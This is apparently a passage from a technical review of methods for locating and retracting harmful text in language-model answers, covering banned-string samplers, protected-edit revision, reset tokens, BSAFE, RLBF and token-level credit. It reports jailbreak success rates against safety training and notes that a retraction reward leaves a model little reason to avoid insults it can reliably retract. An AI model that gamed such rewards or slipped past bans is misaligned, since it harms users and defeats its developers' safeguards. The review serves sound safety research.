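Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a sampler that stops models from overusing stock phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper". It works as follows:

1. After each new token, search the text for any string on a list of unwanted ones.
2. When a whole unwanted string has appeared, go back to its first token.
3. Lower the probability of that token.
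4. Rule out tokens that are much less probable than the best remaining one, and draw again.

The new probability in step 3 is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no ban) to 1 (in effect a complete ban). If the sampler draws the same token again, it lets the string stand at that position, which prevents an endless loop.

Waiting for the whole string avoids blocking other words that share its first token. If a model's vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns this way, GPT-5's grade for one model's writing quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. Their sampler removed all 8,000 patterns without lowering the quality.

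The sampler matches strings, so it misses the same insult in other words. Suppose that after "Only an" the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.60 and "amateur" 0.20. With s at 0.2, the probability of "idiot" falls to 0.006, which is less than a tenth of the probability of "amateur", so a typical setting for step 4 rules out "idiot". The model then writes "Only an amateur starts this counter at one", which is still an insult. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or related word forms. The sampler also accepts general patterns, and one eliminated "not X, but Y" sentences from a small model's output, but insults don't share a sentence form that a pattern could describe.

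A complete ban on "idiot" would also ruin an answer about the history of the word. Weaker bans are meant to allow such uses. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. With s at 0.2, "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, but "mural" is still only about 5% as probable, so step 4 rules it out and the model writes "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed 90% of the unwanted phrases in ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

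This exception depends on how few alternatives the model has, and harmful words can lack alternatives too. If the model gave "idiot" a 99% probability, a weak ban would let the insult through. For severe insults, a complete ban seems safer, with exceptions based on the request.

Going back also takes time. The sampler generated 69% fewer tokens per second with 1,000 strings on the list and 96% fewer with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, and a retry that bans one phrase would go back far less often. They leave toxic text to future work. One advantage of a ban over replacing sentence 8 is that it stays in force for the rest of the answer, so it would catch "idiot" again in sentence 11.

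### What to fix and what to protect

Critique-and-revise methods often damage good text because they let the model change anything. To prevent this, *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model one list of things to fix and another of things to leave alone. The paper uses CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks with long instructions and an average of 16.6 requirements each. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. Nearly half of the failed answers missed three or fewer, so a small repair could often have corrected them.

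ContextGuard first reminds the model of the instructions and has it write a draft. The model then lists the requirements it has met, the facts it has used correctly, the points it may have missed and the statements that may be wrong. Further checks depend on the type of task, such as whether the steps of a procedure are in order. Confirmed items go on a "protect" list, and possible faults go on a "fix" list. The model revises once, with both lists in the prompt. If the revision is much shorter than the draft, loses protected content or breaks the required structure, the system returns the draft instead.

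ContextGuard raised the share of tasks solved by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 9.64% to 13.85%, while Self-Refine reached 10.48%. The table compares the full method with a version that has no protect list, starting from the 183 tasks that the model solved without ContextGuard.

| Version | Newly solved | Solved before but not after | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protect list | 140 | 60 | +80 |
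| Without the protect list | 108 | 88 | +20 |

The protect list looks much less effective when requirements are counted individually. Revision broke 9.3% of the already met requirements with the list and 9.5% without it. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences, because one broken requirement fails the whole task. Even with the list, a third of the previously solved tasks failed. Some of these losses may come from the new draft rather than the revision, but the list is only an instruction, and the model can still rewrite protected text.

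A program can enforce a limit on the model's edits. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects research proposals that present an existing idea as new. The model receives the earlier paper, finds the proposal's claims that the paper already covers, and checks whether the paper also covers anything the proposal still presents as new. It then proposes at most four replacements, each with the exact words to remove and the words to insert. A program confirms that each quoted passage occurs exactly once in the proposal and that the edits are small enough. If either check fails, the original proposal stays.

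Human annotators compared RINI with two simpler methods on 360 proposals, of which 240 clearly needed correction.

| Method | Successful repairs, of 240 faulty proposals | Outputs with a new error, of all 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without the earlier paper | 11.7% | 16 |
| Free revision with the earlier paper | 39.1% | 29 |
| RINI, with the earlier paper | 72.2% | 0 |

The success rates give each research topic equal weight. RINI differs from free revision in both its analysis of the claims and its small edits, so we can't attribute the 33-point gain to local editing alone. The absence of new errors is better evidence that limiting edits helps, because the model can't introduce errors into text it can't change.

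Both ContextGuard and RINI keep the original when an edit fails their checks. This is sensible for an imperfect proposal, but not for an answer that insults the user. If a local edit to such an answer fails, the system should cut the answer back, start again from scratch or refuse.

### Local edits don't always save computation

Replacing one sentence should take far fewer tokens than rewriting all 20. Tao and colleagues point out that a rewrite has to reproduce all the unchanged text, while search and replace copies only the old passage and adds the new one. At 25 tokens per sentence, rewriting the debugging answer takes 500 tokens, while replacing sentence 8 takes about 50, plus a few for formatting.

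The system in *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) answers questions about long conversations and then corrects some of the answers with one to three exact replacements. These local edits did not consistently use fewer tokens than rewriting the same answers from the same evidence, probably because reading took up most of the computation. The answers were usually short, while the retrieved conversations could run to 240,000 characters, and the model had to read them either way. The debugging answer comes with much less to read, so a local edit might save more there.

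MemMend reduced calls to the model by reviewing only answers that claimed a lack of information, responded to a question asking for a list or a number, or were longer than 20 words. This took 54% fewer calls than reviewing every answer. Word overlap with the reference answers was about the same, but a model judge gave slightly lower scores.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Local edits raised word overlap by 0.82 points more than rewriting did, but the judge's scores showed no clear difference. On a second test, which had 451 questions, a general instruction to revise every answer corrected three wrong answers and spoiled 34 right ones. Editing every answer locally raised the number of right answers from 183 to 185. On a third test, the judge gave repeated rewriting 51.5 points and MemMend 46.8, mostly because the rewritten answers were more complete. Shi and Li acknowledge that exact replacements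 can be too rigid when an answer needs reorganising.

### Correction inside a diffusion model

A masked diffusion model can correct a text by masking the tokens that get low confidence and predicting them again. Its confidence in a visible token is the probability it would give that token at that position. This method works only if wrong tokens get low confidence, and ordinary training doesn't teach the model to do that.

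*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* adds wrong tokens to the training text. After masking part of a text, the researchers replaced about 10% of the visible tokens with random ones and trained the model to predict the originals. To test the method, they took working programs, changed one to five tokens and kept the versions that failed. The model masked every token whose confidence was 0.9 or less and refilled the blanks, for up to four rounds. The table gives the results for LLaDA-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, when one token was wrong.

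| Additional training | Wrong token had the lowest confidence | Programs correct after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 55.1% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| With wrong tokens | 60.8% | 72.5% | 62.3% |

After the training, the model ranked the wrong token as the most doubtful about four times as often. The success rate rose less, partly because the ordinary models also masked many of the wrong tokens without ranking them first. The decline after the first round comes mostly from one test set, where the model inserted a formatting mark that made the scoring software treat the program as empty.

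The method can't change the length of a text, so it couldn't shorten sentence 8 to "Start this counter at zero". It also failed to repair the models' own incorrect programs, which typically differed from the reference solution by 59 tokens.

Low confidence is an unreliable sign of harm, because the model may assign a high probability to an insult. The system therefore needs a separate way to detect harm. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations after the model has written the first block of the answer. If the classifier labels the block unsafe, the system masks the whole block and part of the user's prompt, in case the prompt contains an attack, and generates again. This could work for an answer that is harmful from the start. It is a poor fit for the debugging answer,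 because the only check may happen before sentence 8 is written, and masking the prompt could erase part of the user's script.

### Learning to leave correct tokens alone

Diffusion models are fast because they fill several blanks at once, but tokens chosen in the same step can contradict each other. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise such tokens while filling the remaining blanks. One small component selects the blanks to fill, another selects the visible tokens to reconsider, and the main model predicts the tokens for both.

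During training, the researchers replace some correct tokens with plausible wrong ones. The main model's loss has three parts:

$$L = w_M L_{\text{masked}} + w_N L_{\text{wrong}} + w_C L_{\text{correct}}$$

The terms train the model to fill blanks, correct wrong tokens and reproduce correct tokens, and the weights w set how much each term counts. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the last term on school mathematics problems, using a 125-million-parameter model that solves each problem by writing a short program.

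| Blanks filled per step | Accuracy with all three terms | Without training to retain correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.97% | 46.55% |
| 8 | 44.05% | 7.51% |

At eight blanks per step, the model without this term did far worse than a version that never revised, which scored 30.55%. The model without the term changed an average of 2.31 tokens per answer, compared with 1.27 for the full version. One wrong token can break a program, but about one extra change per answer seems too little to explain the whole loss. The researchers trained the two versions separately, so the one without the term may also have become worse at filling blanks.

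*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* seems to find the opposite. When the researchers also trained a small model on correct visible tokens, its success rate after four rounds fell from 20.5% to 18.2%. The results probably conflict because the two systems use the prediction differently. In the corrective method, the model's confidence determines which tokens to mask, so training on correct tokens makes the model more confident in general and leaves more errors unmasked. In the method of Zheng and colleagues, a separate component chooses the tokens to reconsider. If it picks a correct one by mistake, the main model can still write the same token again. The drop in the corrective method's success rate was also small and came from one training run per version.

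In a separate comparison on the same kind of problems, revising later worked better than revising throughout. Accuracy was 19.0% without revision, 26.5% with revision allowed at any time, and 30.6% with revision allowed only after the model had filled 90% of the answer. Moving the start of revision from 60% to 90% also cut the number of changed tokens by about half. An early change can redirect everything the model has yet to write, while a late one tends to affect only nearby text. If the goal is to keep the other 19 sentences, this is a reason to finish the answer before repairing it, as long as the user doesn't see the draft.

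### Errors in finding and errors in filling

Tao and colleagues separated the two by giving the same filling model different sets of places to edit. The model could see the original program but change only those places. The table covers the 142 requests that needed several changes.

| Places given to the model | Programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| The true ones | 25.4% |
| The true ones plus one unnecessary place | 20.4% |
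| The true ones plus two unnecessary places | 8.5% |
| The true ones, each a line wider on both sides | 7.7% |
| The true ones with one missing | 6.3% |
| Places predicted by a model | 10.6% |

Missing a faulty place did the most damage, but two cases of false blame were nearly as bad. Widening each place by a line was also nearly as bad, because the model then had to reproduce correct code that it could have left alone. Cutting more to be safe can therefore make the result worse, though perhaps less so in prose, where a neighbouring sentence can be reworded and still be correct.

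Both kinds of error in the predicted places lowered the success rate. Adding the missing places raised it from 10.6% to 13.4%, correcting only the boundaries raised it to 14.1%, and doing both raised it to 21.8%.

Seeing the old code also helped the model. When it was given the correct places to edit but not the old code, it succeeded on only 14.1% of these requests. The old code didn't help when there was only one place to edit. Showing the model the old text helps it coordinate several changes, but if that text is an insult, the model may repeat it.

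One can estimate how much of the final error comes from localization by giving the model the true locations and measuring what fraction of the distance to a perfect score disappears. Tao and colleagues also tested a model that edits single tokens, and ran a small test on 64 Wikipedia passages.

| Task and measure | Predicted places | True places | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
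| Code with several changes, programs passing | 10.6% | 25.4% | 17% |
| All code requests, editing single tokens, programs passing | 5.2% | 30.0% | 26% |
| Wikipedia, SARI (words added, kept and deleted) | 0.437 | 0.597 | 28% |
| Wikipedia, edit F1 (match with the reference edits) | 0.376 | 0.927 | 88% |

In code, most of the failures remained even when the model was told exactly which parts to replace, so they came from writing the replacements. The Wikipedia results depend heavily on the measure. Changing the right places probably accounts for much of the edit F1 score, since only 9.4% of the edited passages matched the reference exactly even when the model was told which places to change. But an exact match is too strict for prose, because many wordings can be equally good.

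These diffusion models were also weak at writing code. On requests with a single change, search and replace without any help succeeded more often (48.5%) than the filling model did when given the correct location (30.9%). A stronger model would make fewer filling errors, so localization errors would make up a larger share of those that remained.

In the debugging answer, the gap should be easy to fill, because there are many polite ways to tell the user to start the counter at zero. The main risks are missing sentence 15 and cutting too much. In o3's answer about pyrotechnics, a critic can easily find the electrical figures, but replacing them is harder. Accurate figures would restore the harm, and inaccurate ones could injure a technician who relied on them, so the system has to write a different answer that leaves the figures out.

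## Models trained to retract their own text

In most of the repairs described so far, separate software decides what to cut from an answer. Developers can also train the model itself to signal, while it is still writing, that some of what it has written should be removed. Researchers usually call this backtracking. "Retraction" is a clearer name, because most of these methods remove the text only from what the user sees.

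If the model retracts sentence 8 of the debugging answer as soon as it has written it, sentences 9 to 20 don't exist yet, so there is no later text that depends on the insult or needs to be saved. The remaining problem is how far back to cut. A method from 2024 discards everything, while one from 2026 discards a stated number of tokens.

### Discarding the whole answer

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token when an answer turns unsafe. The model then writes a new answer, and the software shows the user only what follows the token.

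Each training example has a request x, a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer. A safety classifier tests random openings of the unsafe answer until it finds one that is already unsafe, u. The opening has to contain enough harm for the model to recognise, but a long one would teach the model to waste tokens before retracting. The first stage of training minimises this loss, averaged over the examples:

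$$L = -\log P(\text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x,\, u) \;-\; \log P(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to retract after an unsafe opening and then answer safely. The second is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. The unsafe opening u appears only as input and is excluded from the loss. Training the model to predict u would make it more likely to write that opening.

This stage had little effect by itself. Llama-3-8B retracted 0.2% of its answers to a set of 1,033 safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues then added preference training with two kinds of pairs. The first kind trained the model to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. The second trained it to prefer a safe answer over one that starts safely, resets and then becomes unsafe. After this stage, Llama-3-8B retracted 49.9% of its answers. The table gives the percentage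 of final answers that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, without retraction | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| First stage, with retraction | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Both stages, without retraction | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| Both stages, with retraction | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For these figures, the models always took the most probable token. When they drew tokens at random, 14.4% of Llama's answers were unsafe without retraction and 2.8% with it. Zhang and colleagues also let the model without retraction answer twice and kept the safer answer, but this was still less safe than a single answer from the retracting model. If all requests were equally risky, two independent attempts would both be unsafe only 2.1% of the time (0.144²), less than the retracting model's 2.8%. The failures must therefore cluster on certain requests, as they did in the earlier retry experiments. On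 at least some of these requests, the retracting model did better than a clean second attempt.

On the safety prompts, retraction delayed the first useful token by about one second and reduced useful tokens per second by about 12%. On ordinary requests, the models retracted so rarely that throughput hardly changed. Developers can make retraction less frequent by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score before the model draws a token. Subtracting 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 0.007, removed most of the slowdown and kept safety similar. Subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers.

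Retraction also helped against four kinds of attack on the models' safety training, but 2.6% to 37% of attempts on Llama still succeeded, depending on the attack.

### Retracting harmless text

Llama retracted half of its answers, although only about 5% of the comparison model's answers were unsafe. If the two models started harmful answers about equally often, roughly nine in ten retractions removed harmless text. In one example, a user asks for a tutorial on spreading fake news. The model declines, retracts its refusal and then declines again at greater length.

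The preference pairs may encourage this. In every pair that discourages retraction, the answer that retracts also ends badly, so the model may learn only to avoid the bad ending. No pair compares a safe answer with one that retracts safe text and then writes more safe text. Zhang and colleagues mention this kind of pair but left it out for simplicity.

A second refusal wastes only time, but other false retractions could remove something useful. False retractions could also easily outnumber justified ones in ordinary use, where harm is rare. If one answer in 1,000 contained an insult, and the model retracted every insult as well as text from 1% of the harmless answers, about ten of every 11 retractions would be false.

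Even when a reset is justified, it works poorly for the debugging answer because it discards seven good sentences along with the insult. The model then has to explain the bug again from the beginning.

### Copying the fault and replacing it

Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, wanted to avoid this waste. Their example is a model that writes pages of good code and one offensive comment. They trained models to continue as follows after a harmful passage:

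1. Write a marker that names the violated policy, such as toxicity.
2. Copy the harmful passage exactly.
3. Write a second marker that introduces the replacement.
4. Write the replacement and continue the answer.

In the debugging answer, the model would copy "Only an idiot starts this counter at one", write "Start this counter at zero" and go on to sentence 9. Like a critic's quotation, the copy identifies the exact text to cut.

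Copying the harmful passage takes as many tokens as the passage itself and puts it into the context a second time. In Gumaan's experiments with tool calls, quoting a failed call again made the model more likely to repeat it. The model also learns to produce the copy, so BSAFE, unlike the reset method, trains it to write harmful text, though only directly after a marker.

When each policy has its own marker, a provider can raise or lower that marker's score to make the model retract more or less often for that reason. A medical researcher could switch off retractions of medical information and keep those for racism. For a comedy roast, a provider could switch off only the marker for insults.

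Gemma2 27B, a Google model, wrote 128,000 training examples, including the harmful passages and their replacements. Sel and colleagues tested BSAFE on 100 answers that started well and turned toxic partway through. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Gemma2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of them, compared with 45% for a version trained to reset and 9% for the BSAFE version. The reset version followed a recipe from a group other than Zhang and colleagues, so the test does not directly compare BSAFE with their reset token. The judge checked only for harm, so a harmless but wrong replacement would have counted as a successful repair.

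### Counting back from the fault

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaced the copy with a count of the tokens to delete. Its method, RLBF, trains the model to write a marker for the type of harm and then a command meaning "backtrack by X tokens". The software deletes the X tokens before the marker from the displayed answer, and the model continues.

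Suppose the sentence "Only an idiot starts this counter at one." is nine tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model would write "backtrack by 9 tokens" and then "Start this counter at zero." Backtracking by eight tokens would leave "Only" in the answer, and backtracking by ten would also delete the full stop of sentence 7. The paper doesn't report how often the models choose the right number.

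On answers with a retraction, RLBF used an average of 72.6 fewer tokens than BSAFE. When the researchers rewrote RLBF's corrections in BSAFE's format, the difference was 79.1 tokens. The formats differ mainly in that BSAFE's includes a copy of the retracted passage, so a typical retracted passage is probably about 80 tokens long, or three sentences of the debugging answer.

The training examples also changed. BSAFE's data had made the model's ordinary answers worse, and a model trained on it won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard instruction-tuned model. The new data, called BSAFE+, starts from good answers instead:

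1. The model that will later receive the training writes a safe answer to a real request.
2. Another model call inserts a harmful passage at a random point, written to fit the text around it, and marks where the harm begins and which policy it violates.
3. A program counts the tokens in the passage to get X.
4. The model learns to follow the passage with the right marker, the command to go back X tokens and the original safe continuation.

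Because the developers inserted the harmful passage, they know exactly where it is and how to continue well in the model's own style. A model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons with the standard model, so its answers were about equally good. The paper's formula omits the inserted passage from the model's input, which is presumably a mistake, because the model can't learn to recognise text it isn't given.

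The inserted insults in this data may not resemble the harm a model produces by itself, so RLBF adds reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with a language model as the critic. The critic returns "No" if it finds nothing wrong. Otherwise it returns the whole answer with each harmful passage marked and a minimal correction beside it. In "A good leader is a man who works really hard", for example, it marks "man" and suggests "person". The marks show where each harmful passage starts and ends, so a program can compare them with the passage that the model retracted.

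### When retraction earns a reward

The critic's report determines one reward for the whole answer.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and retracts nothing | +1 |
| Writes harmful text and doesn't retract it | −1 |
| Retracts harmless text | −0.5 |
| Retracts harmful text and continues safely, coherently and usefully | +1 |
| Retracts harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |

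Sel and colleagues don't calculate when retraction pays, but it follows from these numbers. Suppose the model has just written a doubtful sentence, the rest of the answer is safe, and the critic will judge the sentence harmful with probability p. If every correction succeeds, retracting has a higher expected reward than keeping the sentence when

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-0.5) \;>\; (1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot (-1)$$

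The left side is 1.5p − 0.5 and the right side is 1 − 2p, so retraction pays when p is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. A model that maximises this reward will retract some sentences that are more likely harmless than harmful. If corrections succeed only with probability c, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{1.5}{2.3 + 1.2c}$$

The threshold is about 52% when c is 50% and 65% when corrections always fail, so a model that is bad at rewriting should retract less often. For a blunt sentence like "This is a beginner's mistake", with perhaps a 30% chance of an objection, keeping it scores 0.4 on average and retracting it scores -0.05.

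A clean answer and a successfully corrected one both earn +1, so the rewards don't encourage the model to insult the user on purpose, but they also do little to discourage an insult that it can reliably retract.

### Correction more than prevention

Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a second version of the test, an attack introduced harmful content partway through an answer. The table gives the range of harmful results across the five models, in percent. Circuit Breakers is an earlier method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it is about to produce harmful content.

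| Training | Harmful requests | Harm introduced partway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24–28 | 68–81 |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 22–25 | 61–72 |
| Circuit Breakers | 17–21 | 13–18 |
| BSAFE+ | 14–17 | 3–6 |
| RLBF | 1–2 | 3–7 |

BSAFE+ already did as well as RLBF when the harm started partway through an answer, probably because its training examples closely resemble this test. Reinforcement learning made a large difference on the plain harmful requests, which fits the idea that a model needs practice on its own mistakes as well as inserted ones.

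Sel and colleagues suggest that RLBF may also make the model less likely to write harmful text in the first place, but their ablation indicates that this is the smaller part of the effect. When they prevented one model from producing any retraction signal, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% on the same test after ordinary instruction tuning. Retraction therefore accounted for about 17 points of the 23-point improvement, and better first drafts for the other six. The split is approximate, because a model that has learned to rely on retraction may behave oddly without it. When they blocked retraction only in the middle of answers, the rate was 7%, so much of the benefit came from retractions near the beginning or end.

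The critic didn't need to be very accurate. The main critic was right on about 98% of 100 handmade examples. With a critic that was right 82% of the time, the final models still gave harmful answers to only 2% to 4% of the LMSYS requests. The critic's mistakes probably averaged out over the many training answers.

Models trained with RLBF scored within 0.3 points of the ordinary models on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Other published attacks succeeded against them 1.0% to 4.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% to 84.3% against ordinary instruction-tuned models.

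These tests don't measure the main advantage of cutting back by a number of tokens, keeping the good text. When a request is harmful, refusing it is usually a perfect result, so a full reset would do just as well. A better test would use long answers with one bad sentence and measure how much of the other text remained. The paper also doesn't report RLBF's rate of false retractions, so it is unclear whether the penalty of 0.5 solves the problem seen with the reset token.

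### Hidden from the user but not from the model

After a reset, the unsafe text stays in the model's context. It also stays there under RLBF, which deletes text only from the displayed answer, so the insult, the marker and the command are still in context when the model writes its polite version of sentence 8.

Retraction can introduce a new kind of error, in which the model refers to text it has retracted. It might apologise for a rude remark that the user never saw, or write "the same goes for line 40" when the sentence this refers to is gone. RLBF's reward discourages this because the displayed answer has to be coherent, but BSAFE+ on its own has no such check.

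A system can also remove the retracted text from the model's context. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) trained Llama2-7B to use a backspace token that deletes the token before it. A model caches intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them to write later tokens. When the model produces a backspace, the software also removes the deleted token's results from this cache, so the model continues as if it had never written that token.

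Deleting text takes little computation only when the text is at the end. *KVEraser* (2026) explains that deleting a passage from the middle leaves the cache before it valid, but the passage still influences the stored results for everything after it. Removing that influence exactly requires processing all the later text again. If the model retracts sentence 8 immediately, the software can drop the last nine entries, but if a critic objects to it only after sentence 20, the software has to reprocess the 12 sentences after it.

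Cundy and Ermon taught a model to use a backspace by inserting random wrong tokens into the training text, each followed by a deletion. They also trained the model on its own output, with a loss that penalises it for drifting from normal text. The backspace didn't help without that loss. On a measure of similarity to human writing, where 1 is best, the ordinary model scored 0.85, a model with a backspace but ordinary training scored 0.84, and the full method scored 0.91. In four arithmetic examples with wrong digits already in the answer, the trained model deleted the wrong digits in all four and reached the right answer in three.

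Deleting one token at a time may be a poor way to remove an insult. *Reviser* (2026) describes small models that can write and delete text. Of their 68,526 deletions, all but 15 removed the token they had just written, and the most frequently deleted tokens included "the" and commas. These models correct small slips but hardly ever go back over a phrase. To remove sentence 8, a model would have to choose "delete" nine times in a row, even when the remaining text looks fine.

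After a complete deletion, as after a clean restart, the model may repeat the fault. To avoid this, the new attempt needs some randomness, a ban on the old wording, or a short note about the failure.

### Why the retracted text may do little harm

Cheng and colleagues' *Contextual Drag* experiments showed that failed drafts usually make later attempts worse. But RLBF and the reset token work well with the failed text still in the context.

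One reason may be that a safe answer is easier to produce than a correct answer to a mathematics problem, because a harmful request has many acceptable refusals. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and even a slight influence from wrong reasoning can make the model miss it. The old text might still affect the tone or content of the new answer without making it unsafe, and a judge that checks only for safety would not detect that.

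Training is another likely reason. These models see many examples in which safe text follows a harmful passage, so they can learn to stop continuing the earlier text once they retract it. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in mathematics. When the model they trained to start afresh recognised a wrong draft, it solved 52.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, about as many as the original model did without a draft. But on the 2025 problems, the training lowered accuracy in such cases from 43.3% to 38.7%, so it didn't reliably cancel the draft's influence.

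*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to give safe answers even after their reasoning becomes unsafe. The unsafe reasoning stays in the context. During training, a streaming guard finds the point where the reasoning becomes unsafe, and the software saves everything up to that point. The model later continues from these saved openings and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. On harmless requests, it earns a reward only if it doesn't refuse.

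On one set of prompts designed to get past safety training, retraction training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 48.1% to 91.3%. A method that used a fixed collection of unsafe openings reached 74.9%. Models can therefore learn to turn away from harmful text that is still in their context, especially if they wrote it themselves. But when the reasoning became harmful gradually, the same model recovered only 23.5% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter model 37%, both up from 0% before training. The remaining failures could occur because the models don't detect the harm or because they can't turn away from it.

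To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare continuations of the same answers with and without the retracted text. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did something similar with wrong solutions to mathematics problems, 80 by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS-120B. Another model identified where each solution began a line of reasoning that it later abandoned. The researchers then kept that reasoning, replaced it with a short summary or removed it, and sampled eight continuations of each version. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

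| Model and branch | Branch kept | Summary only | Branch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes after they change course. The true effect may be smaller, because the test used only solutions that had ended in a wrong answer. The chance of success tends to fall over the course of a failed solution, so going back to almost any earlier point would raise it.

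A version for harmful text could avoid this problem by choosing answers according to the model's retraction signal, whatever happened afterwards. From each signal, the model would continue many times under three conditions:

- The retracted passage stays in the context.
- The software removes the passage, the signal and their cached results.
- The software removes them and adds a short note that the last sentence insulted the user.

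Researchers would then count new insults and check whether the answer still explains the bug. If the first condition does as well as the others, training has largely cancelled the influence of the old text. If it does worse, developers could improve these methods just by clearing the cache. A model that has always seen its retracted text might do badly without it because the situation is unfamiliar, so a fair test should also train a version of the model under each condition. None of the papers on harmful text made this comparison.

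### Streaming and use in real products

To hide a retracted insult from the user, the software has to hold back the most recent tokens in a buffer. If a typical retracted passage is about 80 tokens long, the buffer has to hold at least that many, although Sel and colleagues describe RLBF's buffer as small. At the writing speeds they assume for hosted models, this would delay all answers, including harmless ones, by about three to four seconds. A model that retracts at the end of each bad sentence could use a much shorter buffer, of about 25 tokens for the debugging answer.

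The model may emit the reset token at the very end of its answer and retract everything, so no fixed buffer is long enough to guarantee that the user never sees discarded text. To guarantee that, the system must wait for the complete answer before showing any of it.

The models tested on harmful text all have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at noticing faults and judging how many tokens to retract. The old text may also influence them less, since wrong drafts barely affected GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on most of Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests. But a strong chat model rarely insults anyone, so developers would have few natural mistakes to train on, and false retractions could outnumber useful ones.

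Meta employees worked on the reset token, and Google employees worked on BSAFE and RLBF, but none of the papers reports using its method in a public chatbot. As of December 2026, no such use appears to be publicly known.

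## Training on located errors so that they do not recur

Repairing an answer doesn't change the model's parameters, so if a system replaces sentence 8 of the debugging answer, the model is just as likely to insult the next user who pastes in that script. When Sel and colleagues blocked RLBF's retractions, they found that training a model to retract its own text also leaves much of this tendency in place. To prevent the insult, training has to make it less probable, ideally without doing the same to the 18 good sentences around it.

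### One score for every token

GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimization, gives every token in an answer the same credit. That credit is the answer's advantage, which compares the reward of answer i with those of the whole group of G answers to the same request:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the model answers the debugging request four times, and each answer earns 1 if it is acceptable and 0 otherwise.

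| Result | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One answer passes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two answers pass | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All four fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All four pass | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the working fix gets −0.58 whenever the same answer contains an insult. This undeserved penalty averages out only over many groups, and long answers have more of it to average out.

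When all four answers in a group fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on olympiad-level mathematics problems, and at the start more than 80% of its groups contained no correct solution. When harm is rare, the problem is that too few answers fail. If one answer in 1,000 contains an insult, 99.6% of groups of four contain none, so the model learns nothing about insults from them.

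A single score can also combine several largely unrelated qualities. In *AnchorCredit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate a product's packaged weight and size and to judge whether it is foldable. Under GRPO, an answer that gets only the foldability right can have a negative advantage, which discourages the correct part too. AnchorCredit computes a separate advantage for each of the three results. It then uses the model's attention, the weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones, to estimate which sentences of the reasoning contributed to each result.

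This lowered the relative error on weight from 30.9% to 25.1%. When Li and colleagues averaged over three training runs, the error fell less, from 28.4% to 26.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from assigning credit within the reasoning, since using separate advantages for the final values alone lowered the weight error only to 30.8%. The method requires results that software can find in the text and check. Tests could check the fix in the debugging answer, but politeness is a property of every sentence and has no final value from which to trace attention.

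### Rewards for single sentences

The idea of rewarding parts of an answer is older than these methods. In a 2023 experiment on toxic text, Wu and colleagues scored the text with a toxicity classifier after every sentence, and rewarded sentence j by how much it lowered the score:

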